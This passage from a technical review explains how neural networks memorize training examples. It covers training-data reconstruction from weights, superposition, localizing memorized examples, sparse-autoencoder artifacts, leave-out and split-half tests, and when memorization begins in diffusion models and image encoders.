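The requirement to activate the same neurons often limits how far apart the new images can be. But Refael and colleagues show that for networks with one hidden layer, there is no limit if the training images don't span the whole input space. For example, suppose a corner pixel is zero in every training image. Each hidden neuron's incoming weights are a blend of training images, so its weight for that pixel is also zero, and the pixel has no effect on the network. Someone could replace every training image with two copies, one with a corner value of 1,000 and the other with −1,000, and give each copy half the multiplier. The equation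 would still hold, and all the new images would still be on the margin, so knowing the margin wouldn't help an attacker reject them.

A set of 500 images spans at most 500 dimensions, while CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so experiments of this size always have hidden directions like the corner pixel, though usually spread over many pixels. The theorem doesn't cover the networks that Haim and colleagues used for images, which had two hidden layers. It doesn't cover their circle either, because 20 points around a circle span the whole plane. Points there can still split, but only over distances where the same neurons stay active, which are probably very short in a network with thousands of neurons.

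### What prior knowledge contributes

Knowing the range of possible pixel values rules out the copies with corner values of 1,000 and −1,000. If pixels must be between 0 and 1, a pixel that is always zero can't be split at all, because two nonnegative numbers average to zero only if both are zero. Other splits are still possible, but the two values can't be as far apart.

Refael and colleagues tested the effect of such knowledge with 500 artificial training points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions. They ran the search without a penalty on the range and represented the attacker's knowledge by the radius of the sphere on which the candidates started. All the runs reached similar values of the objective, between 330 and 332. An exact solution would have reached zero, so the experiment compares equally imperfect solutions. The recovered points were farther from the training data when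 the starting radius was wrong, probably because the equations constrain only weighted sums of the candidates in the hidden directions, so the candidates keep much of their random starting values in those directions.

Refael and colleagues also shifted the pixel values of all the CIFAR-10 training images, without adjusting the search to match. After a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions only vaguely resembled some of the training images, and after a shift of 5 the attack failed completely. Many of the results looked like averages of several training images, as expected from the merging argument. They propose a secret shift as a defense, but acknowledge that an attacker might work out the shift from the network.

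They also argue that longer training makes the attack less reliable, because points can split farther when the network is closer to a stationary point. Haim and colleagues reported that more training improved their reconstructions, although cutting training from a million passes through the data to 10,000 made little difference. These results can both be true, because the theorem concerns which solutions exist, while the experiments show which ones a search finds from a sensible starting point.

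Refael and colleagues describe mixed evidence from earlier work. Runkel and others found in 2024 that reconstructions depend heavily on the starting point and can include plausible images that were never in the training set. Smorodinsky and others proved in 2025 that reconstruction works under restrictive assumptions, including that each training example is a single number.

Some other models don't allow this kind of splitting at all. Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*, studied kernel methods, which make predictions by adding up functions centered on the training examples:

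$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

With a Gaussian kernel, $k(x, x_i)$ is a smooth bump that peaks at $x_i$. No weighted sum of bumps centered at 0.2 and 0.5 equals a bump centered at 0.4. Barzilai and colleagues proved that for many common kernels, any set of candidates that reproduces the model's outputs at enough random inputs must include every training example. The attacker doesn't need to see the model's parameters. Barzilai and colleagues also recovered recognizable faces from a kernel model trained on 500 celebrity photographs. Non-uniqueness therefore comes from how ReLU networks compute, not from learning from examples in general.

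For ReLU networks, Refael and colleagues' objection means that an attacker can't be sure which recovered images are real. An auditor who has the training set could check by training a network on a random half of the photographs and applying the swap test to the candidates. This would also provide the missing baseline for chance matches.

The objection also resembles the legal argument that recovering an image with outside help doesn't prove that the weights contain a copy. Its strength depends on the kind of help. A trained generator could have memorized a photograph and supplied it during the search, but a range of allowed pixel values can't supply one. If a search that uses only the weights and such a range returns a recognizable training image, the details specific to that image almost certainly came from the weights.

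## Whether a unit stands for a feature or a single example

Reconstructing a photograph from a network's weights can show that the network carries information about that photograph, but not which unit uses the information. To interpret a lipstick unit, a researcher needs to know whether it represents a property that many photographs share (a generalizing feature) or a single photograph (a data point feature).

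A network could memorize a photograph by dedicating a neuron to it. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that this would be wasteful, since every memorized example would use up a neuron. They suggest that networks instead use superposition to store memorized examples in shared neurons.

### More features than dimensions

A layer with two neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions. It can represent more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition, but then each feature slightly activates the others. This interference does little harm if the features are rarely active together. Memorized examples are ideal for superposition because the network receives only one at a time.

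*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes three cases for a layer with $m$ neurons and data with $n$ features. In the first, the layer represents at most $m$ features, and their directions can all be perpendicular. In the second, it represents more than $m$ but fewer than $n$, with overlapping directions, and the network drops the rest. In the third, it represents all $n$ with overlapping directions. When directions overlap, a single neuron usually contributes to several features, so maximizing that neuron can produce a mixture of them. A feature that stands for a single training example is also more likely to be a direction across many neurons than an individual neuron.

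### A network small enough to draw

Henighan and colleagues studied superposition in a toy model. Its inputs are lists of 10,000 numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise random between 0 and 1, so a typical input has about ten active features. After scaling every input to length 1, they trained a network to compress it to two hidden numbers and rebuild it:

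$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make $x'$ close to $x$ for $T$ training examples. Since the hidden layer has two dimensions, we can draw every feature (a column of $W$) and every training example (its $h$) as an arrow on paper.

With a small training set, the feature arrows are scattered, but the example arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon with $T$ corners. With a large training set, five feature arrows point to the corners of a pentagon, and the network barely represents the other 9,995 features.

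The polygon works because ReLU can remove the interference between examples. Two inputs share only 0.01 active features on average, so assume that the training examples share none. Let $r$ be the length of each arrow. When the network receives example $i$, its output before ReLU for a feature $k$ of example $j$ is

$$(h_i \cdot h_j)\,X_{jk} + b_k$$

where $X_{jk}$ is the size of the feature in that example. The product $h_i \cdot h_j$ equals $r^2$ for the correct example and at most $r^2\cos(2\pi/T)$ for any other. Setting $b_k = -r^2\cos(2\pi/T)\,X_{jk}$ therefore pushes the features of every wrong example to zero or below, and ReLU removes them. The features of the correct example come out at exactly the right size if $r^2 = 1/(1-\cos(2\pi/T))$. That requires arrows of length 1.2 for 5 examples and 22.5 for 100. With unlimited numerical precision, two hidden numbers are enough to memorize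 any number of such examples.

### Measuring what the hidden layer represents

To track the change from examples to features, Henighan and colleagues measure how much of the hidden layer each example has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat h_i \cdot h_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat h_i$ is $h_i$ scaled to length 1, and the sum covers all training examples, including $i$. If every other arrow is perpendicular to $h_i$, then $D_i = 1$. Other arrows in similar directions lower $D_i$.

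In a regular pentagon, the cosines between one arrow and each of the five, including itself, are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Their squares add up to 2.5, so $D = r^2/(2.5\,r^2) = 0.4$. For any regular polygon with $T \geq 3$ corners, the squares add up to $T/2$, so $D = 2/T$ and each example gets an equal share of the two dimensions. $D$ can be calculated the same way for features by replacing the $h_j$ with the columns of $W$.

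In small training sets, the examples had values of about $2/T$ and the features had values near zero. In large sets, five features had large values and the examples had small ones. The values for the five features were somewhat below 0.4, probably because the small vectors for thousands of other features add to the denominator.

Two outside researchers replicated the main result. Adam Jermyn found the same pattern, but generalizing features appeared at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and the irregular stage before them began at about 100 examples instead of 700. Nobody could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, made each one appear more often, and got very similar arrangements of arrows.

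Jermyn also tested two explanations for when the change happens. One was that weight decay keeps the arrows short, which eventually prevents the network from packing in more examples, but changing the weight decay didn't affect when the change happened. The other was that the network needs to see each feature several times in different combinations. When Jermyn varied how rare the features were, the networks learned generalizing features once each feature had appeared about ten times, though this rule was less accurate for networks with more hidden dimensions.

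A network can also learn data point features alongside generalizing ones. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network used one of the five places in its hidden layer for the repeated example and the other four for generalizing features. Repeating an example two or three times didn't have this effect. Five copies may be enough because reconstructing the repeated example can then reduce the error by more than reconstructing another feature can. By a rough count, the squared lengths of the 30,000 examples total 30,000, or 3 for each of the 10,000 features, while those of the five copies total 5.

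Henighan and colleagues couldn't explain what the network represented in the stage between examples and features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), an informal research note, attributes much of that stage to poor optimization. With better learning rates, solutions that memorized the training examples had the lowest training error up to about 500,000 examples. The rule of ten appearances may therefore describe what ordinary training finds rather than the best fit to the training data. Beyond about 1,000 examples, the better-optimized networks increasingly memorized clusters of related examples instead of individual ones. A unit that responds to forty studio shots of one lipstick would be similar.

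### Learning a rule together with its exceptions

The toy network has very little capacity, so examples and features compete for it. Larger networks may be able to store both. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes training data in which most labels follow a rule and the rest are random. A successful learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and recall the random labels.

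A linear model can't do both well, but some kernel methods can. For random inputs with many dimensions, the theory of Farné and colleagues allows a simple kernel to stand in for many others:

$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is the normalized similarity between two inputs. Two random inputs with 3,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in size, so $\rho^2$ is only about 0.0004. An input compared with itself has $\rho = \rho^2 = 1$. The first term can thus combine weak evidence from many examples into a rule, while the second affects almost nothing except the model's answer for the training example itself. With the right balance between $\mu_1$ and $\mu_\star$, kernel ridge regression recalled every random label and still applied the rule as well as this type of model can.

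Farné and colleagues then trained convolutional networks on correctly labeled photographs of cats and dogs, plus 1,228 photographs of cars, each labeled "cat" or "dog" at random. They froze the features the networks had learned and refitted only the output layer. With the features of a four-layer network, the output layer that did best on new cats and dogs also gave every car its random label.

### Looking for memorized examples in real networks

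Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so researchers often give some training images random labels, which the network can fit only by memorizing them.

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues used wrong labels in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) and concluded that memorization happens mainly in the deeper layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10 percent wrong labels, reset one layer to its starting weights, and retrained that layer on correctly labeled images only. For most choices of layer, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have contained enough information to produce those labels.

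Maini and colleagues then looked for individual neurons. They tested 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 correctly labeled images. For each image, they switched off one neuron at a time (in convolutional layers, a whole channel) until the prediction changed, each time choosing the one that mattered most to that image and least to the others. This took an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabeled images and 15.7 for correctly labeled ones. In both cases, the neurons were scattered across layers.

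These numbers don't show that about five neurons store each wrong label. A wrong label conflicts with what the network has learned from similar images, so the prediction may be fragile. Switching off a few neurons could change it to the correct class even if many others also store the wrong label.

In another experiment, Maini and colleagues controlled where memorization happened. They reserved a few neurons for each training image and activated them only when the network trained on that image, while the other neurons were always active. Switching off all the reserved neurons after training reduced accuracy on the mislabeled CIFAR-10 images from 99.3 to 3.1 percent and raised accuracy on new images from 79.3 to 82.7 percent. Accuracy on training images presumed to be correctly labeled fell from 99.9 to 90.8 percent, mostly because the network no longer gave the assigned label to images that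 were ambiguous, unusual or in fact mislabeled. A network like this would be a good test for feature visualization, because the experimenter knows which neurons were reserved for which image.

The method may not work well in language models. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a similar attempt to confine repeated text to chosen neurons. The models generalized worse than ordinary ones, and removing the chosen neurons did more damage the longer the models had trained.

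### Separating shared from rarely used weights

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) looks at weights instead of neurons. Curvature measures how sharply a network's error rises when its weights change in a given direction. For a single memorized example, the curvature is high in some directions, because a small change can destroy the memory. But different memorized examples depend on different directions. If one example in a thousand has a curvature of 100 in some direction and the others have none, the average is 0.1. A direction in which every example has a curvature of 1 has an average of 1, so the shared direction has the higher average curvature.

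To estimate the average curvature for a weight matrix, Merullo and colleagues collect the activations $a$ entering it and the gradients $g$ at its output, and compute

$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

They divide the matrix into components, each of which reads along one eigenvector of $A$ and writes along one eigenvector of $G$. They estimate each component's curvature as the product of the two eigenvalues, then delete the components with the lowest estimates.

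In an image classifier trained with 10 percent random labels, the edit reduced the share of memorized wrong labels that the classifier reproduced from 81.6 to 3.5 percent. After the edit, the classifier gave 66.5 percent of the mislabeled images their correct labels, up from 10.5 percent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. In OLMo-2 7B, a language model, the edit reduced exact recitation of memorized training passages from 99.9 to 3.4 percent.

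The language model also got worse at some other tasks. It kept 95 to 106 percent of its original scores on logical reasoning, but only 74 to 86 percent on factual questions without a source text and 66 to 74 percent on mathematics. In one word problem, it wrote the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Low-curvature components therefore seem to support functions that few inputs need, including recalling rare facts and calculating precisely as well as reciting memorized passages.

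The separation is also too weak to classify a single unit. In one layer of OLMo-2, the lower-curvature half of the directions responded on average 23.1 percent more strongly to memorized text than to other text. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar limitation for a different measure, the curvature of the error with respect to the input image. This measure could be used to detect that a model as a whole had begun to memorize, but not to determine how often it copied a particular image.

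### Features that fire on one document

Because individual neurons often mix several features, researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for the underlying directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations $a$ as a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from that list. As *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains, training minimizes

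$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\big]$$

where $\hat a$ is the rebuilt version and $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute feature strengths.

An autoencoder can memorize training examples just as a language model can, so a data point feature that fires only on one document and its duplicates may come from the autoencoder rather than the language model. A research note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes this problem in a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. The transcoder formed a data point feature for an example that the underlying model had not memorized. This happens only if the example appears repeatedly in the transcoder's training data and the training penalizes feature activations.

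The penalty can favor using a single feature for a whole document. If a document activates ten perpendicular features, each with strength 1, the penalty term $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is 10. A single feature pointing in their combined direction can represent the same activations with a strength of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. But an autoencoder has a limited number of features, so reserving one for a document is worthwhile only if the document comes up often.

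Evidence suggests that autoencoders favor common text in this way. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that autoencoders organize themselves around the most frequent short sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). They rebuilt the activations for more frequent sequences more accurately and with fewer features. The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, and only 30 percent of the features were shared between different random starts.

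Removing the duplicates from the autoencoder's training data wouldn't show whether the feature comes from the model or the autoencoder. If the feature disappeared, the autoencoder might have created it, or it might no longer have enough examples to detect a real feature of the model. As with an image prior, a better control is a model that wasn't trained on the example. The researcher can train an autoencoder on that model in the same way, with the repeated document included, and check whether the feature still forms.

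### Showing the unit fresh examples

A more direct check works for any unit. Suppose a unit that responds to lipsticks responds most strongly to photograph 412. The researcher shows the unit cropped and recolored versions of that photograph, new photographs of the same product, and held-out photographs of other lipsticks. If the unit has memorized photograph 412, it should respond to the edited versions and little else. If it has learned the product, it should also respond to the new photographs of that product. Only a unit that has learned something more general should respond to the other lipsticks too.

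The held-out photographs must not include a copy of photograph 412, because a copy would make a memorized example look like a concept. They should include lipsticks that resemble the one in it, because a unit that has learned "green lipstick" won't respond to red ones.

ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs and 50 validation photographs per class, so a unit that responds alike to both groups will have a training photograph as its top photograph about 96 percent of the time. Finding that the unit's top photograph comes from the training set is therefore not enough to show memorization. A fair comparison needs equal numbers from each group. Because photograph 412 was selected for its high response, the researcher should also compare it with the top held-out photograph, not the average one.

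*Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) introduced UnitMem, a score that is high when a unit responds much more strongly to one training image than to the rest. To check that the score didn't merely detect concepts, the researchers increased the share of training images containing wheels. A unit that had learned "wheel" would respond to all of these images and get a low score. Some units kept very high scores, so they weren't general wheel detectors. However, a unit can also respond to just one training image because no other image shows its concept. If the training set contains a single green lipstick, researchers would need to test the unit on held-out images of green lipsticks to tell whether it has learned the color or memorized the photograph.

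Even when a unit responds to fresh examples, the researcher may have the wrong concept. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. The Quora questions that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. New questions about songs might well activate the neuron too, which would seem to confirm a concept that fits only Quora.

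Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions, and 14 percent of random sets of sentences. Random directions produce patterns partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top ten in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. A coherent set of top examples is therefore poor evidence that a unit represents a concept.

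Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly does this by checking that each unit's top examples come from at least two parts of a varied text collection. For the lipstick unit, the new photographs should include bathroom shelves and handbags as well as shop catalogues.

### When many units share a memory

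All these checks can miss a memorized example if no single unit represents it. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes a neuron in a model that had learned addition and then memorized some incorrect answers. The neuron normally responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. After the model memorized an incorrect answer to one problem, the neuron's response to that problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its overall pattern stayed largely the same. The neuron would still respond normally to new sums. Activation maximization would show only ordinary sums, because it searches for strong responses and this neuron contributes to the memory by failing to respond.

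Evidence from larger language models also suggests that memorization is spread out. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which a memorized paragraph depended on many triggers mixed with the model's general language abilities. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found influences throughout the Pythia models, peaking in the lower layers.

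In image generators, the evidence seems to conflict. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) traced memorization in diffusion models mostly to a few attention heads in the early layers. These heads contained 61.4 percent of the neurons that an earlier method had linked to the same memorized prompts. But *Finding DoRI* (2025) found that different inputs, optimized to retrieve the same memorized image, produced very different activation patterns in every type of layer. Both results can be correct if a given prompt retrieves the image through those heads and other inputs retrieve it in other ways. Switching off the heads would then stop that prompt from retrieving the image without removing the image from the model.

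Searching for a combination of units creates the opposite problem. BERT's last layer has 768 dimensions, so for any 768 sentences with linearly independent activations, there is a direction that responds to one chosen sentence and gives exactly zero for the other 767. Such a direction exists whether or not the model trained on the chosen sentence. A direction that singles out photograph 412 is therefore evidence of memorization only if the same search singles out held-out photographs less clearly.

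## Retraining without the example

A similarity score can show that an optimized image resembles a training photograph, but not that the image depends on it. To test dependence, a researcher can retrain the network without that photograph and repeat the optimization.

One retrained network isn't enough, though. Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, so the picture may change even between two networks trained on identical data. The comparison therefore needs several networks trained with photograph 412 and several trained without it. The result describes the training procedure, not one particular network. If the procedure produces a near-copy in one run out of ten, the average effect is small, but the network under study may come from that run.

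### Leaving out many examples at once

Counterfactual memorization is the average effect that training on an example has on the model's performance on that example. Measuring it seems to require training separate networks for every example. An estimate with a standard error of $\sigma$ takes roughly $1/\sigma^2$ networks per example, so 50,000 examples at a standard error of 0.1 would take about five million networks.

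Feldman and Zhang avoid this cost by using every network to test every example. They train each network on a random 70 percent of the data, so about 70 percent of the networks train on any given example and the rest don't. The estimate for example $i$, an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{mem}}(i) = \Pr_k\big[h_k(x_i)=y_i \mid i \in I_k\big] - \Pr_k\big[h_k(x_i)=y_i \mid i \notin I_k\big]$$

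where $h_k$ is the $k$-th network and $I_k$ is the set of examples it trained on. The table applies this to ten imaginary networks.

| Photograph | Trained on it | Of these, correct | Didn't train on it | Of these, correct | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lipstick behind a glass of water | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.86 − 0.33 = 0.52 |
| Red lipstick on a white background | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
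| Blurred lipstick that is hard to learn | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.14 − 0 = 0.14 |

With three networks in a group, one changed answer would move the estimate for the green lipstick by a third. Feldman and Zhang used 2,000 networks for ImageNet. For each photograph, about 600 of the networks were trained without it, so the standard error is at most about 0.024. Larger training subsets would come closer to leaving out a single example, but if each subset contained 99 percent of the data, only about 20 of the 2,000 networks would lack a given photograph.

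About 32 percent of ImageNet's training photographs had a memorization estimate of at least 0.3. Photographs with estimates near zero were typical of their class, while those near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabeled. Removing the 32 percent lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorized photographs were more useful than average, even though some were mislabeled.

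In CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found training images that each strongly influenced the answer for at least one test image. They then removed all of these training images and retrained. Accuracy fell from 72.1 to 45.4 percent on the affected test images, but only from 76.1 to 73.5 percent on the whole test set, and the affected images account for nearly all of that overall drop. So a network can memorize one example of a rare kind and then use it to recognize another. For example, a network with a single green lipstick in its training set might recognize a second one. In the pairs with the strongest influence, however, the test image was nearly always a near-duplicate of the training image or came from the same set of photographs.

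To save time, Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all the data, kept its internal layers, and retrained only the last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it identified only 38 memorized examples, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. The frozen layers had already been trained on every example, so leaving an example out of a subset did not remove its influence. For the same reason, anyone testing an optimized image would have to retrain the whole network.

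For an optimized image, the natural change is to replace correct labels with similarity. Let $x^*_k$ be the image that the search returns for the lipstick output of network $k$, and let $s$ be a measure of similarity. Then

$$\Delta_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{k:\, i \in I_k} s(x^*_k, x_i) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{k:\, i \notin I_k} s(x^*_k, x_i)$$

estimates how much of the resemblance to photograph $i$ depends on training with it. If all the pictures look like photograph 412 and $\Delta_{412}$ is near zero, the other photographs are enough to produce the resemblance.

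Testing a single photograph this way could take as few as six networks. With three that trained on it and three that didn't, there are 20 ways to assign the labels "with" and "without". If the true assignment gives the largest difference of the 20, the p-value is 0.05. With four of each, there are 70 assignments and the p-value can be as low as 0.014. Choosing the photograph by looking at the original network and then testing it on newly trained ones avoids the bias that would otherwise come from picking the closest match out of 1,300 photographs.

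$\Delta_i$ would miss a picture like the green smear, which depends on a photograph without resembling it. The researcher could detect this dependence by comparing the pictures with each other and checking whether those from networks trained on the photograph form a separate group.

Random subsets also can't test a unit that depends on all forty studio shots of one product. If each shot has a 30 percent chance of being left out, the chance that all forty are missing from one network's training set is about $10^{-21}$, so the researcher would need to include or leave out all forty together.

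### Two models that share no photographs

Training a model on each half of the data tests for dependence on all the photographs at once. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of diffusion models on separate sets of celebrity faces, then had both generate an image from the same random noise. If two models have learned the same way of removing noise, they should turn the same noise into the same face.

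With 1 to 100 training images each, the models produced near-copies of images in their own training sets, so the two outputs had little in common. With 1,000 images, the outputs still resembled training images, but some regions were distorted. With 100,000 images, the two models usually produced nearly identical faces, which did not resemble the closest images in either training set. For bedroom pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, 20,000 images per model were enough for close agreement. The number of images needed depends on the architecture, the resolution and the kind of image.

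When the two models' outputs match, a photograph that only one model was trained on can't explain how either output looks, because the other model produced the same thing without it. This is much stronger evidence than a failed search for near-copies, because it doesn't need a distance measure that recognizes every kind of copy, and it also applies to mosaics of patches from several photographs.

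The comparison has a precise statistical meaning. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the functions that two models learn from independent training sets, $\bar f$ the average over all such training sets, and $f^\star$ the ideal function. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert f_1 - f^\star\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar f - f^\star\rVert^2 + V, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert f_1 - f_2\rVert^2 = 2V$$

where $V = \mathbb{E}\lVert f_1 - \bar f\rVert^2$ is the variance, the part of the error that depends on which examples the model happened to get. Disagreement between the models measures $V$ even if nobody knows $f^\star$. It gives no information about the other part, the bias, which both models share. Two models that always produced a gray square would agree perfectly. Kadkhodaie and colleagues take the high quality of the faces as a sign that the bias is small, but acknowledge that quality doesn't guarantee this.

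The main weakness of this test is that if both halves contain the same photograph, both models can memorize it and agree. Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 before training, but like other pixel comparisons, this can miss a mirrored or cropped copy. It also leaves in different photographs of the same celebrity, so two models could agree on a face because both had learned that person. As with the studio shots, keeping all photographs of one subject in the same half solves this problem.

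Disagreement is harder to interpret, because a tiny difference between models can decide which face emerges even when neither model is copying anything. Even with 100,000 training images, some pairs of outputs showed clearly different faces. Kadkhodaie and colleagues traced one case in which the two images developed similarly until about halfway and then diverged.

For an optimized explanation, the design would train two classifiers on separate halves of the data and run the same search on both, from the same starting point. Both searches would use the same generator as a prior, so both could produce a photograph that the generator memorized. To prevent this, the generator should be trained on a third set of photographs, with no duplicates of those in either half.

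### When memorization begins

The result of a split-half comparison also depends on how long the models train. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) reports a comparison with 2,048 celebrity faces per model, with images generated throughout training. At first the two models produced nearly identical images. After a certain point the images diverged, and each model's grew more similar to its own training set. So 2,048 images per model can be enough for the two models to produce nearly identical images if training stops early.

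Favero and colleagues then measured when models trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images began to copy them. The number of training steps before copying began was roughly proportional to the number of images. By the end of training, copies made up about 1 percent of the output for the largest set and 100 percent for the smaller ones. When they stopped training on the 16,384 images just as copying began, none of the model's outputs were copies, although it had about half a billion weights. A diffusion model for text followed the same pattern.

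Because of this delay, a model can produce good images for a period before it starts copying. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained models on small grayscale faces. The models produced good images after about 100,000 steps regardless of the number of faces in the training set, but began copying after about 300 steps per face. With 1,000 faces, the period of good images without copying would last from about step 100,000 to step 300,000, and with 10,000 faces, until about step 3 million. Wider networks reached both points sooner.

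A larger training set delays copying even when the model sees each image just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by using every training image at every step, so that models with larger training sets saw each image as often as the others did.

Favero and colleagues explain the delay with a theory of kernel methods. They divide what a diffusion model could learn from $P$ images into a general part, which depends on the whole distribution, and small corrections that pull outputs toward individual training images. Each correction matters only near one image, which makes up $1/P$ of the data, so the time to learn it grows in proportion to $P$, while the time to learn the general part doesn't grow with $P$.

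Later work mostly supports the rule. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports that, in both diffusion models and GPT-style models that predict the next token, the onset of memorization grows as $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\alpha$ is about 1.0 to 1.1. It also found that larger GPT-style models memorized sooner. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that early stopping and this rule largely explain why large diffusion models don't memorize most of their data. They also found that standard measures of image quality gave nearly the same values whether computed against training images or test images, even as a model went from producing new images to producing copies, so good scores on these measures are not evidence against copying.

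The order in which a model memorizes examples is less clear. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that common kinds of examples appear in a model's output earlier than rare ones, even when the training set has no duplicates. This need not contradict Feldman and Zhang's finding that classifiers mostly memorized unusual examples, because the two studies measure different things. A classifier can label a photograph of a typical red lipstick correctly without having seen it, so the photograph gets a low leave-out score. A generator may still reproduce that photograph early, since its outputs are often close to typical lipsticks.

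Classifiers also follow a different timetable. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) measures the number of passes through the data that a network needs to reach 95 percent accuracy on its training set, and fits it with

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

for $n$ training images. The number of times a network must see each image falls toward $a$ as the training set grows. This holds for random labels, which a network can only memorize, as well as for true ones. A large training set is therefore less reassuring for a classifier than for a generator, although fitting a label needn't store what the photograph looks like.

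Repeating the optimization on copies of the network saved earlier in training could be a first check that takes little compute. If the image becomes a near-copy of a training photograph only late in training, memorization is a plausible cause. But later training also refines concepts, so only retraining without that photograph can confirm memorization.

### Recovering what a crop leaves out

An image encoder turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other programs can use. Many encoders are trained without labels to give similar embeddings to two crops of the same photograph. A crop showing only water may then get an embedding similar to that of a crop of the swan beside it. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) used this effect to test whether encoders memorize individual photographs.

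They divided ImageNet's training photographs into sets $A$, $B$ and $X$, and trained one encoder on $A$ and another on $B$. From a photograph in $A$, they took a crop of the background that didn't include the labeled object. They computed the crop's embedding with the first encoder, found the photographs in $X$ with the most similar embeddings, and used the most common label among them to guess the missing object. Then they did the same with the second encoder, which hadn't been trained on the photograph.

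The second encoder measures how much anyone could guess from the background. If the crop shows a basketball player, both encoders should identify a basketball. If only the encoder trained on $A$ identifies the object, that encoder probably memorized something about that photograph or others like it in $A$.

For an encoder trained with VICReg, the vote was right for nearly 95 percent of the crops in the most confident 1 percent. For the most confident 20 percent, the encoder trained on the photographs beat the other by less than 10 percentage points after 250 passes through the data and by more than 30 points after 1,000 passes. Other training methods gave smaller gaps, as small as 8 points.

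Meehan and colleagues also counted individual photographs. After 1,000 training passes, the encoder trained on a photograph was the only one to identify its object in more than 15 percent of cases. The encoder trained without it was the only one to do so in less than 5 percent, which must be due to chance. The difference suggests that the VICReg encoder had memorized at least 10 percent of its training photographs in this sense.

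Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 photographs made almost no difference. Meehan and colleagues kept the number of passes at 1,000, so an encoder with five times as many photographs trained for about five times as many steps. The result is therefore compatible with the later onset in diffusion models, because the extra steps would offset a delay proportional to the size of the training set.

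The retrieved photographs show what the encoders had associated with a crop. When a crop included part of a dam's concrete structure, both encoders retrieved dams. When another crop showed only water, the encoder trained on the full photograph still retrieved dams, while the other retrieved things like sea turtles and submarines. For some photographs of badgers, the encoder trained on them retrieved the right species, European or American, although ImageNet's labels don't distinguish the two.

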